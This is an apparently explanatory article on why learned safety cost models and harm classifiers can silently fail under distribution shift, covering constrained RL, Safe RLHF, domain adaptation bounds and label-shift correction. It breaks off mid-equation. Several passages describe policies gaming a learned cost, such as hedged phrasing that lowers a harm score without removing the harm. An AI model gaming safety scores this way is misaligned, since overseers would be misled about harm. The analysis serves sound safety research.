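# Learned safety cost functions under distribution shift

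## Learned cost functions and the constraints they stand for

A learned cost function is a trained model that scores how harmful or undesirable a behaviour is. Engineers use one when the actual requirement, such as "do not hit anyone" or "do not help with a poisoning", is too resource-intensive or too vague to check at every step. The score stands in for the requirement, but it can be wrong about whether a behaviour meets it, and no error message will appear.

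In a simulated navigation task called Button, a robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards, moving obstacles and wrong buttons. Each collision adds one point to its cost, which may average at most 40 points per 1,000-step episode. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, hid this rule from the robot and trained a cost function on comparisons between runs, plus a label for whether each run kept to the limit. The robot finished training with an average learned cost of −0.51, just within the learned limit of zero, but its true cost was 50.78. This failure did not show in the cost function's accuracy, which was 82%, compared with 80% for another cost function whose robot stayed within the true limit at 37.51. Human error cannot explain the result, because the labels came from the simulator's own collision count.

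The *true constraint*, written c*, is the requirement that matters. People usually observe it only through expensive labels or after the event. The *learned cost function*, or *cost model*, written ĉ, is trained to stand in for it.

### Constrained decision problems

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Where safety matters, designers usually add a second signal for cost. The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. It has states s, actions a, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward r, a cost c, a limit d, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The task is to find the policy π that solves

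maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]  subject to  J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

The limit d applies to the expected cost. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes the constraint soft, because a policy may visit a very costly state if it does so rarely enough. A hard constraint sets d to the lowest cost any run can have, usually zero.

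Most algorithms combine the two goals into one objective, the Lagrangian J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d). The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily the objective penalizes cost. Training raises λ while cost is above the limit d and lowers it when cost is below. Once ĉ replaces c, training adjusts λ using only the learned cost, so in Button, extra collisions would not have raised λ as long as the learned cost stayed at zero.

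### Three ways to learn a cost

One source of data is expert behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes the reward is known and looks for the constraint that explains why experts gave some of it up. If the shortest route crosses a region that no expert enters, the algorithm marks that region as forbidden, plans again, and repeats until its path matches theirs. The reasoning relies on the lemma that a path that earns more than the best permitted path must break the constraint somewhere, though the lemma does not show where. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses this lemma to train without any unsafe examples.

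Feedback on the agent's own behaviour is more direct. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator, human or automatic, watches runs and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. Each state gets its segment's label, and the cost model learns to classify a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. An unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe, so the model's only errors are safe states classified as unsafe. The learned cost ĉ is therefore an upper bound on the true cost c*, and any policy within the limit on ĉ is also within the limit on c*.

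The proof of this guarantee assumes feedback on every state, but Chirra and colleagues note that a policy in training keeps reaching unlabelled states. The method's caution can also hurt task performance. When Li and colleagues ran it on Button, the learned cost was 78.04 and the true cost was 4.26. The robot avoided nearly all collisions but failed at the task, with a return of −2.01, compared with 8.96 for a robot trained on the true cost.

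The third source is harm labels on text. Its best-known form comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, who adapted the constrained setup to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for tuning chat models to people's preferences. Here the state is a prompt x and the action is a response y. Crowdworkers first mark each question-and-answer pair as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories. They then compare two responses to the same prompt and rank them for harmlessness, separately from helpfulness. The cost model C(y, x) minimises

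L = −E[log σ(C(y_w, x) − C(y_l, x))] − E[log σ(s_w · C(y_w, x)) + log σ(s_l · C(y_l, x))]

where y_w is the more harmful response of the pair and y_l the less harmful one, s is +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for a harmless one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The first term is a pairwise ranking loss, based on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. It is lower when the more harmful response gets the higher score. On its own it cannot set a threshold for safety, because adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and so the loss, unchanged. The second term sets the threshold at zero. A harmful response adds about 0.13 to the loss if its score is +2 and about 2.13 if its score is −2, so training pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the score of an imaginary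 response exactly on the boundary, which should rank as less harmful than every harmful response and more harmful than every harmless one.

With a zero point in place, C can serve as a constraint. Ideally every response would score at or below zero, but no training method can guarantee this for all possible responses. Dai and colleagues therefore constrain the average instead, requiring E[C] + d ≤ 0, where d now acts as an adjustable margin. The average can meet this constraint even when some responses score above zero. With d at zero, for example, nine responses at −1 are enough to offset one at +9. Over three rounds of training, each with fresh labels, the share of responses to their test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The crowdworkers' labels only approximate the true constraint, though, since agreement between annotators on safety was 66.53%.

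This type of cost model failed in Button. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss, which constrains the ranks and signs of the scores but not their sizes. Collisions come in clusters, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is often badly placed to avoid the next, so a few runs have far higher costs than the rest. The learned scores were spread almost symmetrically, without that long tail, and their average was too low. The rival cost function pushes the scores of unsafe runs past a positive margin instead of just past zero, which stretches the tail. It also differs in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the margin's effect.

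Many content filters don't use the ranking. A *harm classifier* learns only from labels, and sorts prompts, responses or an agent's actions into harmful and harmless. A large language model can also read a written policy and apply it directly. However, OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples could still outperform its own policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard.

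### Four kinds of shift

All of these models are trained on one distribution of cases, the *source*, and applied to another, the *target*. The effect on ĉ depends on what differs between the two.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the rule linking input to harm stays the same. For example, a driving cost model trained on dry daylight scenes might be used on a rainy night. What counts as a collision hasn't changed, but the model has to score scenes unlike any it has seen. In text moderation, a classifier trained on short exchanges may encounter conversations hundreds of messages long. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, but it attributed this to the chat model's safety training, not to a classifier.

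*Label shift* is a change in the share of harmful cases, or *prevalence*, while harmful and harmless cases each look as they did before. For example, a taxi fleet might move to a district with twice as many near-misses, all of familiar types. In text, label shift often comes from how people build training sets. A developer may train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages and then deploy where harm is very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

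*Concept shift* means that the same input has a different correct label in the target. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a motorway. A gap that is safe in good weather and slow traffic is too small in bad weather at speed. If the gap is the cost model's only input, a change in the weather changes the correct label for the same input. If the weather is also an input, the same change is covariate shift, so the type of shift depends on the model's inputs. In moderation, concept shift also occurs when the policy changes. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests, so a reply that encouraged such reliance could now fail, whereas the earlier tests did not cover it.

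The last kind, *policy-induced shift*, is the change of distribution that follows when someone trains or selects a policy against the cost model. A driving policy rewarded for arriving sooner may learn a way of cutting in that no recorded driver used and that ĉ scores as harmless. A chat model may learn a polite, hedged phrasing that lowers the score without removing the harmful content. Both examples are hypothetical, but Li and colleagues measured something close to the first. On a simpler navigation task with a cost limit of 20, their cost model led to a true cost of 22.70 when all its labels came from runs collected in advance, and 18.50 when some came from the current policy's runs.

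Any of these changes can cause *decoupling*, in which the learned cost no longer predicts the true cost. Decoupling is *silent* when the scores, confidence and flag rate all still look normal.

### The constraint gap

The damage from a wrong cost function can be put in one number. The *constraint gap* is a policy's expected true cost minus its expected learned cost in a given environment. Write ρ for the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits, with later steps discounted: ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a). Over an endless run, any discounted total then equals an average under ρ divided by 1 − γ. Subtracting one total from the other gives

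J_c*(π) − J_ĉ(π) = E[c* − ĉ] / (1 − γ)

with the expectation over ρ. Suppose ĉ is too low by 0.01 per step on average, and γ is 0.99. The gap is 0.01/0.01 = 1, one whole unit of cost that no one detects. At γ = 0.999 it would be ten. Button has a fixed length and no discounting in its collision count, so there the number of steps plays the role of 1/(1 − γ), and an excess of 10.78 collisions over 1,000 steps works out at about 0.011 per step. An error of that size is easy to overlook in any single score.

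The formula requires the true and learned costs to share a unit. The method of Chirra and colleagues ensures this, but a Safe RLHF score does not, so the fair comparison there is between each cost and its own limit. The formula also averages over what this policy does in this environment. A test on source data weights the same error differently, so its result can be near zero even when the gap is large.

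### Missed harm and false alarms

The sign of the gap matters as much as its size. A negative gap makes the policy give up reward unnecessarily, as the overcautious robot did in Button, while a positive gap lets the policy break the true constraint while appearing to satisfy it. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify underestimates of future cost as a key factor in constraint violations during training. The same reasoning applies to the cost function itself, because the optimiser will choose an action more often if its cost looks too low.

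A classifier's *missed-harm rate* is the share of harmful cases that it scores as acceptable, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. OpenAI said that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, a classifier had usually underestimated the severity, and that the company was adjusting thresholds in response.

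Waymo's driverless taxis had to balance a similar pair of errors with very unequal stakes. They should not hold up a school bus, but they must stay stopped while its red lights flash. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. In some cars that had stopped for a bus, the software then determined that they were in its way, and they drove past it. It is unclear from the report whether a learned cost function was responsible, but the failure was silent. The sensors kept working, and the problem came to light through field monitoring and a rising count of incidents. There were 12 citations and no collisions.

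Waymo's fix prioritised staying stopped over getting out of the way, and reached every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the regulator was examining whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations had happened after that date. The violations may have different causes. In a January 2026 case that NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes, the car stopped and sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus had active signals, and the worker answered no. Buses in that district carry cameras that photograph passing vehicles, so evidence about the true constraint did not depend on the car's own assessment.

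Average accuracy is a poor measure of a safety classifier when harm is rare. If p is the prevalence, m the missed-harm rate and f the false alarm rate, accuracy is 1 − pm − (1 − p)f, so m barely affects accuracy when p is small. Signs of suicidal thinking appear in 0.05% of messages, so a classifier that flags nothing is 99.95% accurate even though it misses every case. A classifier with a missed-harm rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% is more useful but less accurate, at about 99.0%. In a million messages, it finds 450 of the 500 that matter but also raises 9,995 false alarms, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and accepts some false positives in order to find enough of the real cases.

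## What domain adaptation bounds can and cannot promise

Developers can measure a cost model's error on source data, where they have labels, but on the target they usually have many inputs and few or no labels. Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that studies how much they can infer about target error from this data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the field's central result for classifiers with two outputs, such as harmful and harmless.

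### The bound and its proof

Let ε_S(h) be the share of source inputs that a harm classifier h labels wrongly, and ε_T(h) the same share on the target. H is a class of classifiers that contains h, for example all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features. The bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The middle term measures the divergence between source and target. Write ε_S(h, h') for the share of source inputs on which two classifiers disagree, and ε_T(h, h') for the share of target inputs. Then

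½ d_HΔH(S, T) = maximum over h, h' in H of |ε_S(h, h') − ε_T(h, h')|

Two distributions count as close if no pair of classifiers in H disagrees much more often on one than on the other. A change in a feature that no classifier in H uses does not increase the divergence.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier h* in H achieves on the two distributions.

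The proof uses the triangle inequality. If h gets an input wrong, then either h disagrees with h* on that input or h* gets it wrong too. On the target this gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h, h*) + ε_T(h*)

The term ε_T(h, h*) compares two classifiers, so it involves no true labels. By the definition of the divergence, it exceeds the same quantity on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T)

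The triangle inequality also gives ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) on the source. Combining the three inequalities bounds the target error of h by its source error plus the divergence term plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

The proof does not restrict how the target differs from the source, so the bound covers covariate, label and concept shift. It also holds for every classifier in H at once. This generality makes the bound loose for the one classifier a developer cares about.

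### Estimating the terms

To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its accuracy on an equal mixture of the two is a, the estimate of ½ d is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 50% gives zero, 55% gives 10 percentage points, and 75% gives 50, so the bound is of little use once source and target inputs are easy to tell apart.

The estimate errs on the unsafe side because it can be too low. A better domain classifier might exist, and the bound needs the maximum over pairs of classifiers, not over single ones. Ben-David and colleagues note that their estimate is a lower bound, while the theorem needs an upper bound, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers.

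Finite samples add a correction of 4√((2v log 2m + log(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class H is. Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative from 1,600 word features, which makes v 1,601, with between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. At m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05 the correction is about 9.7, on a scale where 1 means that every answer is wrong. Reducing it to 0.10 takes roughly 100 million inputs from each distribution. They therefore tested the trend the bound predicts instead of using it as a numerical guarantee, and found that source products further from the target product led to higher target error.

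More data of this kind does not help estimate λ, because λ includes the target error of h*, and measuring that error requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that with enough target labels, nobody would need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored λ in their experiments, reasoning that one good sentiment classifier probably exists for all products.

A harm classifier's developers cannot always assume the same. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which applies the bound to robot foundation models as an analogy, notes that λ captures concept shift. Suppose a new moderation policy reverses the correct label for 4% of inputs while the inputs stay the same. The divergence is zero, but every classifier is wrong on each of those inputs under one policy or the other, so λ is at least 4%. Later theory has mostly kept a similar term. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant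 and colleagues, 2020) tabulates about two dozen groups of bounds and marks most as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

### What a 15% bound allows

If a harm classifier has 3% source error, the divergence is 10 points and λ is 2%, the bound on its target error is 15%. This is a mild shift, since 10 points of divergence corresponds to a domain classifier that is right only 55% of the time. The example also assumes that λ is known, which it never would be in practice.

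If 5% of target cases are harmful, missing all of them adds only 5 percentage points of error. A classifier could therefore miss every harmful case, flag about a tenth of the harmless ones, and still satisfy the bound. Even if its target error were only 3%, the same as its source error, it could miss 60% of the harmful cases.

If a classifier's error rate is at most B and a fraction p of cases are harmful, it misses at most B/p of the harmful cases. To guarantee that it misses fewer than one in five at 5% prevalence, B would have to be below 1%. For the messages with signs of suicidal thinking, which make up 0.05% of the total, B would have to be below 0.01%.

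A more useful bound would condition on harmful cases. The same argument, run on harmful inputs only, gives

m_T ≤ m_S + ½ d_H(harmful source inputs, harmful target inputs)

where m_S and m_T are the missed-harm rates, and ½ d_H is the largest difference, over single classifiers in H, in the share of inputs they flag. There is no λ here, because every input has the same correct label and a classifier that flags everything makes no mistakes. But the divergence now compares harmful inputs with harmful inputs, and finding the harmful ones in the target takes labels. The need for labels has moved from one term to another. Under label shift this divergence is zero by definition and the missed-harm rate carries over unchanged, which is what makes corrections for a changed rate of harm possible.

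### Two worlds with the same data

No formula can remove the need for target labels or assumptions. Suppose 20% of target inputs are unlike anything in the source, such as requests in a language absent from the training data, and the classifier scores all of them as harmless. Whether these inputs are in fact all harmless or all harmful, the source data, target inputs, scores and classifier's confidence could be identical. Any procedure that uses only these must therefore return the same answer in both cases.

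The classifier labels every new input correctly in world A and incorrectly in world B. An error bound that holds in both worlds must therefore be at least 20%, and any single estimate of the error must be off by at least 10 percentage points in one of them. If 5% of the familiar inputs are harmful, the classifier misses at least 83% of harmful inputs in world B.

Assuming covariate shift does not help. In each world, the same labelling rule applies to source and target, but the source contains no examples of how that rule labels the new inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) state in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that bounding error under distribution shift is impossible without assumptions.

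The HΔH bound holds in both worlds. If H contains a good classifier for each world, those two classifiers agree on the source and disagree on 20% of the target, so the divergence is at least 20 percentage points. If H contains a good classifier only for world A, the divergence may be small, but λ is large in world B, and the developer cannot tell which world they are in.

Any tighter guarantee needs an assumption that excludes one of the two worlds, or that excludes new inputs altogether.

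| Assumption | Why the two worlds cannot both occur | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with full support | Every kind of target input also occurs in the source, with the same label | A new language, or a state that only the new policy reaches |
| Label shift | Harmful and harmless inputs each look as before, so no new kinds appear | A new type of harm |
| Small λ for a restricted class H | No classifier in H fits both the source and the second world | A change of moderation policy, or a harm too complex for H |
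| Smooth true cost | An input close to source examples must have a similar cost | A small change of wording that turns a safe request into a harmful one |
| No labelling worse than a simple critic can find | A simple classifier can imply at least as much new error as really occurs | Inputs that someone selected because the model gets them wrong |

Unlabelled data can show whether the new inputs fall outside the source data, which partly tests the first assumption, but it cannot confirm that the labels stayed the same.

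### Reweighting the source data

If the first assumption in the table holds, the target error can be computed from source labels. The density ratio w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) is how much more likely an input is in the target than in the source, and

ε_T(h) = E_S[w(x) · error of h on x]

Importance weighting uses the ratio w of the target density to the source density at each input. Developers rarely know the two densities, but they can estimate the ratio with a domain classifier. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs, and it gives an input probability g of coming from the target, then the estimate is w = g/(1 − g).

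Weighting source examples to match the target distribution increases the variance of the estimate. Suppose night scenes make up 0.5% of the source data for a driving cost model and 50% of the target data. Each night scene then gets a weight of 100, and each day scene about 0.5. Among 10,000 labelled source scenes, the 50 night scenes carry half the total weight. The increase in variance is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is the number of examples divided by the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight here is about 50, so the effective sample size is about 200. Ben-David and colleagues' result for data from several weighted sources leads to the same formula if each example is treated as its own source. The 95% margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality grows from ±1.4 percentage points to ±9.6.

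The method fails when the source distribution does not cover the support of the target distribution. If the source has no night scenes, night scenes contribute nothing to the weighted average, so a classifier that is always right by day and always wrong by night would have an estimated error of zero and a true error of 50%. With exact densities, the weights would average 0.5 instead of 1, which is a warning sign. Implementations that rescale the weights to average 1 remove this warning sign.

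Policy-induced shift makes the weights grow quickly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies importance weighting to reward models, which score how much people prefer a response, and derives a bound on the weighted model's estimation error. In text, the weight of a whole response is the product of one ratio per token. If the mean squared ratio is only 1.02 per token and the tokens behave independently, the mean squared weight of the response is about 52 after 200 tokens and about 2,750 after 400. At 400 tokens, 10,000 labelled responses have an effective sample size of less than four. Importance weighting therefore suits policies that have moved only slightly from the one that produced the data, and it suits short outputs better than long ones.

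### Aligning the representations

Another idea is to change the inputs so that the divergence shrinks. A domain-adversarial network learns features that help classify source examples but don't let a second network tell source from target. This lowers the two measurable terms of the bound, source error and divergence. But λ also changes, because it now depends on the best classifier on the new features.

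*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly this can fail with a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and an input is harmful if it lies between −½ and 1½. A classifier that flags exactly this interval is perfect on both distributions, so λ is zero. A feature map that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can separate them.

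Now, however, the harmful inputs are those above ½ in the source and those below ½ in the target. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so its source error and target error add up to 1. A classifier with no source error therefore gets every target input wrong. The bound still holds, with zero source error, zero divergence and a λ of 1, but nobody can compute λ, the only term that shows the problem.

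Zhao and colleagues also prove that alignment has an unavoidable cost when prevalence differs between source and target. Let Y be the true labels and Z the learned features. Then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

provided that the labels differ at least as much as the features. Here d_JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Perfect alignment makes the second distance zero.

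A harm classifier might train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages and then run where 5% are harmful. If its features are aligned, the bound from Zhao and colleagues puts the combined source and target error at 10% or more. Simple counting gives a stronger result, because a classifier with aligned features flags the same share of messages in source and target. If it flags 50%, it is wrong on at least 45% of target messages, and if it flags 5%, it is wrong on at least 45% of source messages. At any rate in between, the minimum errors on source and target add up to 45 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. It is zero in their one-dimensional example because half of the inputs are harmful on each side, and the example shows that labels can still be swapped when prevalence is equal.

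They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images. In all four transfers they plot, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The three sets contain the digits in different proportions, so the decline fits the theorem, although adversarial training can deteriorate for other reasons. A developer without target labels would see only the improvement in source accuracy.

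*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) applies the method to language models by training a reward model to have low source error and similar representations across domains. Its theorem bounds the target error by the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem requires a reward model whose scores change gradually with the input, and assumes one true reward function for both domains. The one-dimensional example also starts with a single rule for both domains, but after the feature map is applied, no single rule covers both. If the true reward can jump between nearby inputs, the two-worlds problem arises again.

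### f-divergence bounds

Much recent theory tries to replace the divergence with something smaller. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, start from the f-divergences, a family of measures that average some convex function of the density ratio. The best-known member is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Their version counts only differences that show up as disagreement between the given classifier h and some other classifier in H. For KL the bound is

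ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √(2D) + λ

When each answer is either right or wrong, D is the largest KL divergence, over classifiers h' in H, between the rate at which h' disagrees with h on the target and the rate on the source. If the worst h' disagrees with h on 1% of source inputs and 5% of target inputs, D is about 0.041 and the square root adds 29 points, even though the disagreement rose by only 4 points. Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, implies that this square root is never smaller than the difference between the two rates.

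The main improvement comes from restricting h' to classifiers with low source error, which Wang and Mao call localisation. This removes the square root. In the example, the bound on target disagreement drops from about 30% to about 5.3%, close to the actual 5%. However, λ must now be computed over the same restricted set. If the restriction is too strict, it excludes the best joint classifier and λ increases.

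Neither form handles new inputs. If some h' agrees with h on the whole source but disagrees on any part of the target, D is infinite.

Wang and Mao's main experiments use the divergence as a training objective. On Office-Home, a set of object images in four styles, average target accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 68.5% for the method they build on. This result supports the training method but does not measure how close the bound is to the true error.

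### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg do measure that. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their disagreement on the target minus their disagreement on the source:

Δ(h, h') = ε_T(h, h') − ε_S(h, h')

If the true labelling rule y* is the same on source and target, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*), where Δ is how much more h disagrees with y* on target inputs than on source inputs. Since y* is unknown, the method trains a critic to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, then uses the critic's discrepancy in place of Δ(h, y*). The critic is a linear classifier on h's internal features or output scores. If it cannot find much disagreement on target inputs, no simple rule consistent with the source would give h a high target error.

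The bound assumes that Δ(h, y*) is no larger than the critic's discrepancy. With n_S source and n_T target examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where the source error and the discrepancy are the measured values. The last term is far smaller than the correction in the HΔH bound, because it concerns one classifier and one critic. With 5,000 examples on each side and δ = 0.01 it is 4.8 points. Some of Rosenfeld and Garg's target sets had as few as 68 examples, and there it is about 19 points.

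The tests covered 11 image benchmarks. Excluding domain-adversarial models, the bound held in 98.9% of cases when the critic used output scores, and it differed from the true accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points. When the critic used the full internal features, the bound always held, but the average difference rose to 28 points. Four earlier estimation methods were closer, at 7 to 11 points, but they overstated accuracy in at least 70% of cases, so the looser bound is better for safety decisions.

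How far this extends to harm models depends on the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg say this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so the evidence for it is that it has held on past shifts. They expect it to hold because, in natural shifts, neither the target distribution nor the true labels are chosen to defeat a particular classifier. But a policy trained against ĉ, or a person looking for prompts that a filter misses, does something close to choosing the target to defeat the classifier.

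Domain-adversarial training breaks the assumption in a different way. A critic with a large discrepancy can be turned into a good domain classifier by labeling inputs "target" wherever the critic disagrees with h. Features that hide the domain therefore also limit the discrepancy a critic can reach. For models trained this way, the bound based on output scores held in only 75% of cases.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the loss used to train the critic can understate the discrepancy when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. This flaw does not affect a classifier with only the labels harmful and harmless. More worryingly, in their replication on image data, the bound failed more often than the stated δ when δ was small, with both the original loss and their improved one. They also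 altered target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error, and concluded that the method's assumptions may not always hold in practice.

The other paper, *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025), includes a test on harmful text. Mishra and Liu noticed that where source and target overlap, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with h on the same kind of input. Their version ignores disagreement on target inputs that resemble the source. They trained a toxicity classifier on online comments that did not mention Black people and applied it to comments that did, with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments in each group. Accuracy was about 75% on the source and 65% on the target. Without using target labels, the original method predicted a target accuracy of at least 58%, and theirs predicted at least 63%.

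Both predictions were valid, and 63% is impressively close. But toxic comments make up half of the data, so a model with an error of up to 37% could still miss as many as 74% of them. The tighter bounds are also somewhat less reliable. On the image benchmarks, again without domain-adversarial models, the average distance fell from 15 to 12 points, while the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. Mishra and Liu also state that λ returns to the bound if the labelling rule itself changes between source and target. They set it to zero because they cannot calculate it.

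### Bounds for reward and cost models

A cost model usually produces a number, not a yes or no, and what matters is the constraint gap. Under the support assumption, the density ratio gives a limit on the average error per step:

E_T|c* − ĉ| ≤ √(E_S[w²]) · √(E_S[(c* − ĉ)²])

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The first factor is the penalty for the shift, and the second is the model's typical error on source data. With a typical error of 0.01 and a mean squared weight of 50, the bound is 0.071 per step. At γ = 0.99, the constraint gap could then be as large as 7.1 units of cost, compared with 1 unit without the shift.

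*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound for a fixed policy that adds three errors: a sampling error, an error from clipping the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model, and a reward-shift error. The reward-shift error is the square root of the reward model's squared training error, multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Low training error is therefore reassuring only for policies where that factor is small. The policy must also be chosen in advance, so the bound does not cover one that training has selected using the reward model.

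*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds harm more directly, as the excess harm of a learned policy over the best one. The bound depends on the policy's total regret, which includes a part proportional to the error in the estimated harm rate and grows with 1/(1 − γ). The theorem takes that error as given, so using the bound after a shift requires knowing the error on the new distribution, which is the original problem.

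Labelled target examples change the bound more than any refinement of the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture, with weight α on target examples and 1 − α on source examples. Their bound then multiplies the divergence and λ by 1 − α, so both matter less as the target gets more weight. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* draws the practical conclusion for robots that further training works by changing what the model learns from and leaves the distance between the two domains unchanged. With enough labelled target examples, source data no longer lowers the bound. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and a combined divergence and λ of 0.715, Ben-David and colleagues put this threshold at about 3,130 labelled target examples. Above it, the bound is lowest when training uses only target data, however much source data there is.

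## Correcting for a changed rate of harm

If a harm classifier's flag rate jumps from 13.5% to 22% in a week under label shift, its operators can work out how much of the increase is real from the flag rate and the classifier's error rates on source data. They don't have to wait for reviewers to label a new sample.

### When label shift is plausible

Label shift means p_S(x | y) = p_T(x | y), where x is the input and y its true label. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) argues that this assumption suits problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. During an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray.

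Some kinds of harm fit this pattern, such as suicidal thoughts, which lead people to write certain messages. If more people are in distress, the classifier may receive more messages of a familiar type. Other harm labels fit less well. For example, the label for whether a chat model's reply breaks a content policy follows from the text of the reply.

The assumption is safest when the developers caused the shift, for example by sampling harmful and harmless messages at random from real traffic and training on equal numbers of each. It is weaker if hired testers wrote the harmful half. It is also doubtful when an outside cause makes harm more common, because that cause may also change what the harm looks like. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that during the COVID-19 epidemic the infection rate changed along with treatment protocols, the ages of patients and the virus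 itself. A jailbreak that spreads on social media would likewise increase the number of harmful requests and give many of them the same unusual wording.

Estimating prevalence requires a slightly weaker assumption than full label shift. Only the detection rate (one minus the missed-harm rate) and the false alarm rate have to stay the same. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, note that these rates can stay the same even when the inputs change, for instance when images get new backgrounds that don't affect the classifier.

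### Black box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues' method, black box shift estimation, uses only the classifier's predictions. By the law of total probability, the rate of each prediction ŷ on the target is

p_T(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) p_T(y) = Σ_y p_S(ŷ, y) · p_T(y)/p_S(y)

The first step uses the source value of p(ŷ | y), which is valid under label shift, and the second multiplies and divides by p_S(y). In matrix form this is Cw = μ. C is the source confusion matrix, which holds the share of source cases with each combination of prediction and true label. The vector μ holds the prediction rates on the target, and w holds the unknown ratios p_T(y)/p_S(y). Developers can measure C on labelled source data and μ on unlabelled target data, then solve for w.

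Suppose 10% of source inputs are harmful, and the classifier detects 90% of them and flags 5% of the harmless ones. Its confusion matrix is then

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| Not flagged | 0.010 | 0.855 | 0.865 |

On the target it flags 22%, which gives two equations:

0.090 w₁ + 0.045 w₀ = 0.22
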